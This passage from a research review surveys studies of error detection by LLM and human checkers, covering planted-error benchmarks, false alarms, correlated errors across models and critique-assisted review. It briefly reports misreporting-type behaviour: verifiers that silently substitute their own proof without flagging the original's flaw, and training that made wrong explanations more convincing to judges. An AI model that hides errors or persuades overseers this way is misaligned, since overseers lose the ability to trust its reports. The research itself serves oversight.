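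Stricter checking also produced a larger share of false flags. GPT-5.5 detected 68.9% of the errors in astrophysics with a 471-word prompt that only named the four types of error, compared with 61.3% with the much longer structured prompt. But 17% of its flags on the clean copies were clearly false with the shorter prompt, compared with 3% with the longer one. Across the frontier systems, mathematical flags were the least reliable, with 30% clearly false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

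These false-flag figures are less certain than the detection rates. Models did most of the judging for both, but for detection they only had to match a flag to a known error. A human annotator agreed with them on 127 of 132 such decisions, all from one paper. When models judged general flags on clean papers, they had no answer key and often disagreed with one another.

### Why citation errors were easier to find in machine learning

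The largest difference between the fields was in citation errors. With the structured prompt, the three single models together found 16.7% of them in astrophysics and 47.4% in machine learning. The models had no access to the cited papers, so they could rely only on the text and their training.

The researchers first asked whether the two fields had received different kinds of citation error. They had Claude sort the 45 errors in each field into three groups:

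- errors that someone familiar with the field could reject without opening the cited paper, such as a famous method credited to the wrong source
- errors that require the cited paper, such as a changed number
- errors that could belong in either group.

Of the errors that a model could catch from general knowledge, 4 were in astrophysics and 14 were in machine learning. This difference by itself would raise the overall detection rate in machine learning.

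To see how much this mattered, the researchers calculated what the models would have scored in machine learning with the astrophysics mix. They kept the detection rate for each group in machine learning but weighted it by the group's share of the errors in astrophysics. If s is a group's share of the errors and r is its detection rate, the three totals are:

- astrophysics: Σ s(astrophysics) × r(astrophysics) = 16.7%
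- machine learning: Σ s(machine learning) × r(machine learning) = 47.4%
- machine learning with the astrophysics mix: Σ s(astrophysics) × r(machine learning) = 39.6%.

The full gap is 30.7 points. Changing the mix removes 7.8 points, about a quarter. The other 22.9 remain because the models found more errors in machine learning even within the same group.

The researchers attribute this to the models knowing the machine-learning literature better. Skepthical's results support this explanation, since it reads cited papers and its detection rate rose only from 47% to 53%. Such knowledge can help a model find errors. For example, Bianchi and colleagues' GPT-5 checker had no search tool, but it detected that a paper had overstated the size of a well-known dataset a hundredfold.

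The remaining gap could have other causes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 planted the errors in the astrophysics papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro planted those in the machine-learning papers, and Gemini's may have been more obvious. The machine-learning papers were also shorter, with a median of 9 pages against 13. Each group contains few errors, and nobody checked Claude's sorting of them.

The gap also depended on the prompt, and it nearly disappeared when the prompt didn't tell the models to check citations. With that plain prompt, the three models averaged 12% on citation errors in astrophysics and 14% in machine learning.

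### False alarms on company accounts

Financial statements seem well suited to automatic checking, because many of their figures must agree with one another. Assets, for example, must equal liabilities plus equity. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) tested this with annual accounts from 43 large American companies. Each flawed version had one altered number, usually off by 0.5% to 20%. The main test had 43 clean sets of statements and 62 flawed ones.

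Nine of the fourteen model runs flagged 95% to 100% of the clean statements. The table shows results for selected runs and for a simple program that checks 15 fixed accounting relationships.

| Checker | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 51% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 94% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95% |
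| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Program with 15 fixed checks | 52% | 0% |

Most of the false alarms came from treating omitted items as errors, not from bad arithmetic. The statements in the test are simplified and leave out many of the smaller items that full accounts would list. In Cisco's statements, GPT-4.1 correctly added cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion, then reported an error because total current assets were $35.0 billion. The difference consisted of other assets that the simplified statement did not list. Of GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms, 39 followed this pattern of a correct calculation and a mistaken conclusion.

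The instructions probably contributed, because they included a checklist of simplified relationships, such as items that add up to a subtotal. The checklist could reasonably be read to mean that each relationship should hold for the visible items. Panda therefore does not treat the results as a general ranking of the models. One model, MiniMax M2.5, also flagged everything under two other prompts, but the other models were not tested this way.

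The fixed program had the same problem. When it checked 15 relationships that always hold in the simplified data, it raised no false alarms but missed about half of the errors. When Panda added relationships that depend on unlisted items, bringing the total to 30, the program caught every error but also flagged every clean statement.

### A trace left by the planting

The test on which Claude Sonnet 4 scored perfectly also had a flaw. The program that planted the errors multiplied a figure by a percentage and kept the decimals, so $532 million could become $534.66 million in a statement that otherwise used whole millions. In some of its explanations, Claude cited the odd decimals as a reason for suspicion.

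When Panda rounded the altered figures to match the rest of the statement, Claude's detection rate fell from 100% to 79%, though it still raised no false alarms. Qwen 3's fell from 94% to 84%, and Llama 4 Maverick's did not change. The extra decimals in the unrounded figures had therefore helped some models more than others, which could distort comparisons between models as well as raise their scores.

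Panda also found that in 119 of the 1,942 flawed versions in the full collection, the altered number was in a line that the model never received, so no checker could have seen the error. Counting these as misses would have lowered every checker's detection rate.

### How well the planted mix matches real documents

He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, planted errors in a wider range of financial documents, including research reports, insurance contracts and prospectuses. This is a different team from the one that made DeltaBench. The main set has 973 documents, mostly in Chinese, with 4,123 errors. Finance experts supplied examples of common mistakes, GPT-4o wrote new ones to fit each document, and experts removed the unsuitable ones. The team also built a small English set.

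Unusually, the researchers compared their mix of errors with 187 errors from 50 real documents.

| Kind of error | Real documents | Planted | GPT-4o's detection rate on planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, such as an impossible date | 54.5% | 42.9% | 79% |
| Financial knowledge, such as a misused term | 27.7% | 30.3% | 52% |
| Financial reasoning, such as a table that contradicts the text | 17.8% | 26.8% | 57% |

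The researchers deliberately planted a higher proportion of reasoning errors than real documents contain. By the method used in the citation analysis, GPT-4o's overall detection rate would be about 65% with the planted mix of errors and 68% with the real mix. The difference is small, but the calculation corrects only for the proportions of the three broad kinds of error. A planted contradiction may still be easier or harder to find than one that an analyst made by accident.

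GPT-4o had the highest standard F1 score of the models, at 48.3, compared with 63.6 for human checkers. It scored 52.3 on general errors and 38.0 on reasoning errors. The human checkers found fewer of the errors than GPT-4o did, but 83% to 85% of their flags were correct, compared with 28% to 43% of GPT-4o's.

A checker got credit only if it identified both the sentence and the type of error. One document gave the daily volume of waste burned in square metres. GPT-4o flagged the phrase but got no credit because it called the mistake a formatting error instead of a wrong unit. It also flagged "2025" as an impossible date in a document from that year. The researchers ran these tests in May 2025, and current models would probably do better.

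Training on planted errors raised the F1 of a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, from 43.2 to 53.9. He et al. made the training examples with the same process as the test set, but without the human check. The model may have become better at finding financial errors, or it may have learned what GPT-4o's planted errors look like. A test on natural errors would help distinguish these two explanations.

### Natural errors in financial answers that models wrote

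*FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 357 answers to questions about company filings, 190 of them wrong, from agents built on five models. The errors occurred naturally and come with a record of the agent's steps. A language model sorted them by their earliest cause, and no person checked its labels.

| Cause | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Missing, wrong or unsupported evidence | 76.3% |
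| Wrong definition, formula or interpretation | 16.8% |
| Figures that are not comparable | 4.2% |
| Wrong period | 1.6% |
| Error in arithmetic, sign or accounting relationship | 1.1% |

In one case, an agent looked up the wrong table and reported that Walmart's income outside the United States had fallen by 8.9%, when it had risen by 65.6%. In another, an agent divided a Caterpillar segment's revenue by the wrong total. Both calculations could give a wrong answer without any arithmetic mistakes.

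This mix is very different from Panda's test, where every error makes the figures inconsistent. A checker that only repeated the agents' arithmetic would catch very few of the 190 wrong answers. Good results on planted inconsistencies are therefore weak evidence that a checker will catch the errors financial agents usually make.

Guan and colleagues compared a simple LLM judge with their own system, FinVerify. FinVerify uses a language model to extract the figures, sources and definitions, then checks them with fixed rules. It rejects an answer if it finds a violation and abstains if it lacks evidence.

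| | LLM judge | FinVerify |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted (of 190) | 120 | 21 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 69 | 135 |
| Correct answers rejected (of 167) | 12 | 65 |
| Share of accepted answers that were correct | 56.4% | 76.7% |

FinVerify let through far fewer wrong answers than the judge, but it also rejected 39% of the correct ones, compared with 7% for the judge. Its sensitivity (d′) was about 0.8 if abstentions count as unflagged answers and 1.0 if they count as flagged, while the judge's was about 1.1. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that FinVerify was better at telling right answers from wrong ones in this test. It seems to have let through fewer wrong answers because it was stricter.

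This is despite FinVerify's access to filing tables that the judge could not read, and despite Guan and colleagues having designed its rules around the same 190 errors.

FinVerify did much better in another test, where it had official data to check against. Models calculated subtotals from company accounts, and FinVerify compared their answers with figures and formulas the companies had filed with the US securities regulator. It rejected 94 of 96 wrong numerical answers and only 17 of roughly 500 correct ones. The judge, which did not have the full filings, rejected 247 correct answers.

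Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge in both tests. It accepted most of the agents' wrong answers but rejected about half of the correct subtotals. One possible reason is that the agents' answers came with a long record of plausible steps, while the subtotals came with no explanation. The two tests also used different prompts, which may have changed how strict the judge was.

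## How results depend on which model writes and which model checks

The same judge was lenient in one FinVerify test and strict in the other, but too much changed between the tests to show why. Researchers can separate the generator's effect from the verifier's by having many verifiers judge many generators' solutions to the same problems.

### Fifteen models in both roles

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models as both generator and verifier, which makes 225 pairings. The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The problems came from 12 question sets, with 2,347 problems in mathematics, 1,196 in general knowledge and 901 in natural language reasoning.

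Every model answered every problem 64 times. The researchers defined a problem's difficulty by the average share of right answers across all 15 models. Each verifier then judged eight solutions per problem from each generator without seeing the correct answer. Where possible, half of the eight solutions were wrong.

Strong models mostly fail on hard problems, so a simple comparison of detection rates across generators would confuse the generator's skill with the problem's difficulty. The comparison therefore includes only problems that every generator got wrong at least once.

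The prompt told verifiers to look for any mistakes, but the researchers labelled solutions by final answer alone. If a verifier rejected a solution with a correct final answer because of a bad step, that counted as a false alarm.

### Harder problems bring more false alarms

In all three domains, verifiers rejected more sound solutions as the problems got harder, while their detection rates showed no consistent trend.

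Many of these false alarms happened because the verifier solved the problem itself and got it wrong. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and then Bob moves a random ball to hers. Two of Bob's six balls would make the bags match, so the chance is 1/3. GPT-4o calculated 1/5 and rejected a correct solution.

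In 39.1% of GPT-4o's false alarms on hard problems, an LLM judge found a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution. The rest must have other causes. In some, GPT-4o may have noticed faulty reasoning behind a right answer, since right answers reached by faulty reasoning are most common on hard problems.

Some disagreements also depend on a convention, such as whether the reader may use outside knowledge. In one logic problem, the premise is that platypuses are mammals, and the question is whether it follows that they are reptiles. The expected answer is "uncertain", because nothing in the text rules out a mammal being a reptile. Qwen2.5-72B answered "no" and rejected the expected answer, which is a mistake only if the reader has to ignore outside knowledge.

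A simple model shows why difficulty could affect false alarms more than detection. Suppose that a verifier solves each problem and accepts a solution only if the answers match. It finds the right answer with probability s. When it fails, it gives the same wrong answer as a flawed solution with probability m. Then

false-alarm rate = 1 − s

detection rate = 1 − (1 − s)m.

If m is 0.1 and s falls from 0.9 to 0.4, false alarms rise from 10% to 60%, but detection falls only from 99% to 94%.

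Zhou and colleagues separately tested two reasoning models, versions of Qwen3 that think at length before answering. These models also raised fewer false alarms on easier problems and, unlike the other verifiers, detected more errors on them.

### Stronger generators make errors that are harder to detect

The generator strongly affected detection. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. This pattern held for nearly all the verifiers in all three domains. Zhou and colleagues found it again in mathematics with a much larger verifier, Qwen3-235B, and with two other prompts.

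Weak generators often make mistakes that are visible in the text of their solutions. When asked for the chance that two randomly chosen primes have an even sum, Llama-3.1-8B correctly noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but later counted that case as even and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B caught the contradiction. An LLM judge checked wrong solutions from all 15 generators for self-contradictions, basic mathematical mistakes and missing final answers, and found fewer of these errors in solutions from stronger generators. A strong generator is more likely to miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there.

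At least two other factors may have contributed to the drop from 68% to 17%. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same company and may share some misconceptions. Some reference answers may also be wrong. When the reference is wrong, a strong generator is more likely to give the true answer, and a verifier that accepts it is wrongly counted as missing an error. Neither explanation easily accounts for the same trend in nearly every verifier.

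A verifier can narrow the accuracy gap between a weak generator and a strong one, because the weaker generator's errors are easier to filter out. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was right 10.3 percentage points more often than Gemma2-9B. When GPT-4o discarded the solutions it judged wrong, the gap shrank to 2.5 points.

### Being able to solve the problem

Models that solved more problems were generally better verifiers, but the benefit depended on difficulty. The table summarises the results for each domain, where "accuracy" means balanced accuracy.

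| | Mathematics | Knowledge | Natural language reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms on easier problems | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lower detection with stronger generators | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Better solvers are better verifiers, over all problems | Yes, almost linearly | Yes, almost linearly | Yes, less regularly |
| Effect of solving ability on hard problems | Accuracy levels off at about 0.65 | Almost none | None, and accuracy is below 0.5 |

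Solving ability predicted verification accuracy most closely on problems of medium difficulty, where the correlation was above 0.9. It predicted accuracy less closely on easy problems. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved almost all of the easiest mathematics problems, but their accuracy as verifiers differed by about 0.1. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the better verifier notices subtler mistakes.

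Accuracy below 0.5 is worse than guessing, and it probably comes from the format of the questions. A verifier that always gets a three-option question wrong and accepts only solutions that match its own answer will reject every right answer. If it and the generator choose between the two wrong options at random, it will also accept half of the wrong answers, so its balanced accuracy will be 0.25. The same verifier would score 0.44 with ten options, as in the knowledge questions, and close to 0.5 with open-ended answers.

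This departure is therefore weak evidence that reasoning in ordinary language is special. The agreement between domains is also limited evidence about other tasks, because every problem had an objective answer.

### When the ranking of verifiers reverses

GPT-4o was usually a better verifier than Qwen2.5-7B. In natural language reasoning, however, Qwen2.5-7B detected more of the strongest generator's errors. Both models missed more than half of those errors, and GPT-4o still had slightly higher balanced accuracy because it raised fewer false alarms.

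A larger reversal would also affect balanced accuracy. In this invented example, verifier A is the stronger model overall but shares many misconceptions with generator 2.

| | Generator 1: detected | False alarms | Balanced accuracy | Generator 2: detected | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier A | 85% | 10% | 0.88 | 35% | 5% | 0.65 |
| Verifier B | 70% | 15% | 0.78 | 55% | 15% | 0.70 |

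If generator 1 wrote 80% of the flawed solutions in a test set, verifier A would detect 75% of all errors and verifier B 67%. Someone who chose A on that basis and used it to check generator 2 would miss 65% of errors, compared with 45% for B. B detects more errors overall whenever generator 2 writes more than about 43% of the flawed solutions. A test set can therefore lead to the wrong choice of verifier even if its problems match the real task exactly, just as a ranking from one subject can fail in another.

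### Partial retests with newer models

The models in the grid date from 2025 or earlier. Nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment with the frontier models of late 2026, but several newer studies have tested parts of it.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared seven generators, including Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3, on mathematics and factual questions. Three small commercial models judged whether each answer was right, with and without the generator's explanation. The study divided the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the judges had been correct without the explanation. The score is the judges' accuracy with the explanation, averaged over the four groups with equal weight.

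The most accurate generators tended to have the lowest scores, mainly because judges accepted more of their wrong answers. This matches the grid's results for strong generators. The effect of stronger verifiers is less clear, since all three judges were small models.

Training can have this effect within a single model. Zhu and colleagues followed Tulu 3.1 8B through its training on grade-school mathematics, looking at wrong answers that judges had accepted without seeing an explanation. After the model had learned from example answers, its explanations led judges to reject 72% of these. After a further stage that trained it towards preferred answers, its explanations led judges to reject 60%. The later stage may have made the wrong explanations more fluent but no more accurate.

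*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, a recent frontier model, made relatively few reasoning and structural errors in its own proofs but overlooked many such errors when checking other proofs.

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) describes two ways small verifiers fail. Some repeat the flawed argument and approve it. Others repair the proof by substituting their own argument, and never report that the original was wrong. In the second case, the verifier's ability to solve the problem may hide the error.

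### Judges that cannot answer the question

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested whether LLM judges can grade answers to questions they cannot answer themselves. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions. Six models answered all 200 questions. Human annotators graded the 1,200 responses, and then five of the models graded them too.

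The table shows each judge's agreement with the human verdicts, measured by κ as in the olympiad grading study. A "reference" is a correct answer written by a person.

| Judge | Could answer: no reference | With reference | Could not answer: no reference | With reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
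| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, most judges did little better than chance on questions they could not answer. This alone doesn't prove that not knowing the answer was the cause, because those questions were probably harder to grade anyway, and κ also depends on how many responses were right. The effect of the reference is better evidence, because every judge's agreement rose sharply when it had the correct answer, while the questions and responses stayed the same.

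A judge's own answer was not an adequate substitute for a correct reference. On questions that GPT-4o could not answer, giving it its own answer as a reference left κ at 0.13. Deliberately wrong references made judges reject many correct responses. This matters in practice because Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 mathematics and reasoning questions had published references, written by GPT-4, that were wrong or inconsistent.

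### Why models share mistakes

In the simple model of a verifier that solves the problem itself, an error escapes when the verifier makes the same mistake as the generator. The probability m of this would be low if models made wrong answers at random. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models agree on a wrong answer, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. (This is a different team from the one that made HALLMARK.)

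| | 71 models | 349 models |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer, when both models were wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Expected from random choice among the wrong options | 33% | 13% |

Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models should choose the same wrong answer more often than chance predicts. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture. It was also higher between accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. When a Google model and a Writer model were both wrong, they gave the same answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no stated connection between them.

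Grading other models against one model's answers overstated the accuracy of models weaker than that one, because wrong answers that matched its own counted as correct.

The clearest evidence that verifiers favour their own mistakes comes from *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Six small open models answered questions about medical images, then judged their own and one another's wrong answers. The verifiers were not told which model had written each answer. All six were more likely to accept their own errors, even after a statistical adjustment for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each generator's errors were.

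The odds that a verifier accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it had written the answer itself as when another model had. At these ratios, a verifier that accepted half of other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

A model might accept its own errors because it prefers its own style, or because it misreads an image the same way twice. To test this, Jin and colleagues took answers known to be wrong and had the models solve the questions again without seeing those answers. In 79% of cases, the new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it. A verifier would therefore miss many of these errors even if it had no preference for its own work.

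*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) also suggests that models' bias toward their own text is not a general explanation. It tested whether four models were less likely to accept a proven correction when the draft was their own, and found little or no such bias. But accepting a correction is much easier than finding the error, so models could still be poor at checking their own work.

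### Checking with a different model family

If shared mistakes are the problem, a verifier from another model family (a line of related models, such as Llama 3) should help. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, using 37 open models and nine question sets.

Researchers measured how much a verifier improves a generator's results when the generator keeps trying until the verifier accepts a solution. This "verifier gain" is the share of accepted solutions that are right, minus the generator's original accuracy. If a generator is right on 60 of 100 problems, and a verifier detects 70% of errors but wrongly rejects 10% of right solutions, the verifier accepts 54 right solutions and 12 wrong ones. About 82% of the accepted solutions are right, a gain of 22 percentage points. If the verifier detected only 30% of errors, the gain would be 6 points.

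Models gained least from checking their own solutions and most from checks by models from other families. Stronger models accepted more wrong solutions from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Across families, verifiers accepted more wrong solutions from generators whose solutions resembled their own.

Part of the reason may be that newer models already check their work as they solve a problem. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Any error left in a Qwen3 solution has probably survived a check by Qwen3 already, so another check by the same model is less likely to find it.

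Gains were larger for mathematics, sudoku and logic puzzles than for factual questions, which fits the idea that checking a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it. But the gain depends on the generator's accuracy too. The first verifier in the example would add only 3 points to the accuracy of a generator that was already right 95% of the time, so differences in gain between subjects do not directly measure how hard errors are to detect.

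### How much diversity is worth

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found a much smaller benefit from mixing families. They had pairs of models judge fixed statements that neither had written. If the two models accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false statements that both accept is

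p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 20% of false statements and their errors are independent, both will accept 4% of them. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept 9.8%, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing one model with a better one that accepts only 15% has about the same effect, reducing it to 8.1%. Switching to a verifier from a different model family is therefore not worthwhile if that verifier is much weaker.

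The correlations in this example match the averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured within and across model families, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activations. With one type of classifier, both models in a pair accepted 8.9% of false statements when they came from different families and 9.8% when they came from the same family. With another type, pairs from different families did slightly worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

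These results don't necessarily contradict those of Lu and colleagues. A verifier that checks a related model's solution sees only the problems that model got wrong, along with the kind of argument the verifier may produce itself. Gorbett and colleagues acknowledge that errors may be more correlated in that setting than in the one they studied.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested newer models on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Each contained five planted errors. Two separate reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

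The mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from diversity. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third company, did no better alone than the original model. The errors were planted rather than made by Claude, which may hide the main weakness of self-checking. The records of the same-model reviews are incomplete, and Song excluded one run whose origin was uncertain.

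Frontier models still make somewhat different mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 check whether agents' work met listed requirements. The overlap between their mistakes averaged 16.1% for research tasks and 20.6% for coding. Without the models' error rates, these figures don't show whether the mistakes were independent. If overlap means the mistakes two models share as a fraction of all the mistakes either makes, two independent verifiers that are each wrong 10% of the time would overlap by about 5%, and two that are each wrong 30% of the time would overlap by about 18%.

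*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) offers more direct evidence. A panel of Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking selected among answers by Qwen3-235B about as well as the study's default panel of four models. Agreement between strong models was still a useful sign that an answer was right, even though two of the three came from the same company.

### Better checks by the same model

A model can also check its own work more effectively if it does something new the second time. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists several ways to do this. The model can compare several attempts and investigate where they disagree, look up the source for one disputed claim, or follow a checklist written by people.

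Jin and colleagues tried the first approach on medical images. The model answered the question again without seeing its original answer. If the two answers differed, it wrote a narrow question about the image to decide between them, and a fresh run answered that question without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the model had previously accepted, but it also overturned 12.1% of the right ones. It could not catch a mistake that the model made both times, because the two answers then agreed.

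## How well human readers find errors

If two models share a misconception, a person who reads the reasoning may still notice the mistake. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how often people notice errors in a model's moral judgements about pictures. The 800 participants were US crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. Each saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the model's verdict.

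Participants first said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

A model wrote the reasoning chains, and annotators confirmed that they contained no errors. The researchers left some chains unaltered and planted one error in each of the others. To illustrate the three kinds of error, suppose a picture shows a man carrying a parcel away from a neighbour's door, and the description says the neighbour asked him to collect it.

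| Reasoning | How the error might look | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | – | 15.5% |
| Omission | The reasoning never mentions that she asked him | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | It says that she asked him, and later that she did not | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | It says that she is waving from the window | 66.3% |

The false-alarm rate was 15.5%, so sensitivity (d′) was about 1.5 for contradictions, 1.4 for invented details and only 0.7 for omissions.

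### Agreement with the verdict

Each scenario came in two versions, one with a verdict that matched the label in the original test set and one with the opposite verdict. Most readers seem to have agreed with the test set's labels. On reasoning without a planted error, their average agreement was 5.9 out of 7 when the verdict matched the label and 2.5 when it did not.

| Readers who reported an error | Verdict matched the label | Verdict did not match |
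|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

Readers detected more errors of every kind when the verdict was one that most people would reject, but they also raised many more false alarms. Sensitivity fell from about 1.9 to 1.5 for contradictions and from 1.3 to 0.6 for omissions, so such verdicts seem to have made readers stricter without making them better at telling flawed reasoning from sound. These estimates are rough because each percentage comes from about 100 readers, so 4% is about four people.

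Some of the false alarms may also have been reasonable, because reasoning that leads to a wrong verdict usually has a flaw, such as a doubtful premise, even if nobody planted an error there.

Readers who missed a planted error rated their agreement and trust about as highly as readers of unaltered reasoning did. Those who reported an error gave lower ratings, especially for trust (2.0, versus 3.1 for those who missed it). People who agree with a verdict may look less hard for errors, or finding an error may make people less willing to agree. The second explanation is plausible because participants answered the question about errors first. The comparison between matching and opposite verdicts is better evidence that the verdict affects how people read, because the researchers controlled which verdict each reader saw.

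In 27.5% of the cases with an omission, the reader missed it and still reported high agreement or trust. The figure was about half that for the other two kinds of error. (The paper's appendix gives 35% to 42% for omissions under the same definition, so the exact share is uncertain.)

### Confident wording

Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the reasoning, using a neutral version, a hedged version with words such as "might" and "seems", and a confident version with phrases such as "without doubt". Readers reported an error in 50.4% of hedged chains, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Tone had no measurable effect on how much readers agreed with the verdict or trusted the system.

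The researchers conclude that confident wording suppresses scrutiny. But the three percentages seem to include readers who saw reasoning with no planted error, since the percentages average 46%, close to the average for all four kinds of reasoning (48%) and well below the average for the three flawed kinds (58%). If confident wording also reduced false alarms, it may have made readers more lenient rather than less able to spot errors. Either way, readers would miss more errors, and the effect was largest for omissions.

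### Why omissions are easy to miss

Models were also worse at detecting omissions than contradictions. When Park and colleagues gave the task to six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the models detected 70% to 94% of contradictions, 50% to 88% of invented details and 30% to 68% of omissions. In a repeated test with five attempts per chain, 58% of the omissions were missed on all five attempts, while the contradictions were caught every time.

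The models' results on omissions depended heavily on the instructions.

| Instructions to the model | Omissions detected | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether there is a factual or logical error | 31% | 20% |
| Use definitions of the three kinds of error | 79% | 20% |
| Also check for a missing premise | 90% | 50% |

Definitions made the model much better at telling incomplete from complete reasoning. The extra instruction to look for a missing premise mainly made it stricter. This fits the idea that a checker finds more omissions when it knows what to look for. The human readers answered only the general question, so it is unclear whether definitions would have helped them as much.

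Omissions may also be the most common error in reasoning that models write themselves. Park and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as a judge to find errors in chains from the same six models, and it reported omissions more often than either of the other kinds. In a follow-up test, the judge reported at least one error in 23% of GPT-5.2's own chains, but a judge with the same instructions wrongly flagged 20% of the chains known to be sound, so many of the reported errors could be false alarms.

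It is also hard to decide when an omission is an error. People routinely leave out premises they consider obvious, and readers fill them in. Someone who filled in the missing sentence in the parcel example without noticing has understood the argument, but the study counts this as a missed error. There is less room for disagreement about whether a contradiction is an error.

The experiment has other limits. A reader who answered "yes" may have been thinking of something other than the planted error, so the percentages show how often readers reported an error, not how often they located the planted one. Moral questions have disputed answers, so a reader who rejects a premise on principle might report it as an error. The participants were not specialists, and they typically spent about seven minutes on the whole task. They were told to consider whether there was an error, so people who read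 a model's answer in everyday use may notice even fewer errors.

### Critiques that help readers

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) tested whether models could help people find flaws they would otherwise miss. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, they trained a model to criticise summaries, each covering one aspect of a story or article, such as its setting. Paid annotators listed all the flaws they could find, with no time limit.

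Some summaries contained a flaw that another annotator had deliberately hidden. Annotators found the hidden flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time when they also saw eight critiques written by the model. Their other objections did not become noticeably less reliable, since the annotators who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of objections valid with help and 73% without it.

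The largest increase was in objections about coverage, meaning material the summary should have included. Critiques can therefore help people notice omissions, though an omission is probably easier to confirm in a summary than in an argument, because the reader can find the missing material in the original text.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied a harder task, reviewing code that ChatGPT had written. The reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, who could run the code and typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece. Other contractors had planted subtle bugs and had been asked to confirm that a model critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

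ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a version trained to write critiques, both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers did. The reviewers wrote fewer comments, and some did not know the software libraries involved, but they reported far fewer imaginary bugs and trivial faults than the models. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than reviewers working alone, and they reported fewer imaginary or trivial problems than CriticGPT alone.

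The way researchers collect bugs can affect how good people appear to be at finding them. In addition to planted bugs, McAleese and colleagues used natural bugs that an earlier human reviewer had reported. People found the natural bugs more easily, which is unsurprising because the set excluded any that the earlier reviewer had missed.

A further test used answers that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of them not about code. Contractors reviewed the answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, with its critique in front of them. In 24% of cases, they agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly poor rating. Part of this gap comes from selection, since the first group contained only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. The result still shows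 that contractors had missed serious, naturally occurring errors on a careful first reading.

### Arguments trained to win approval

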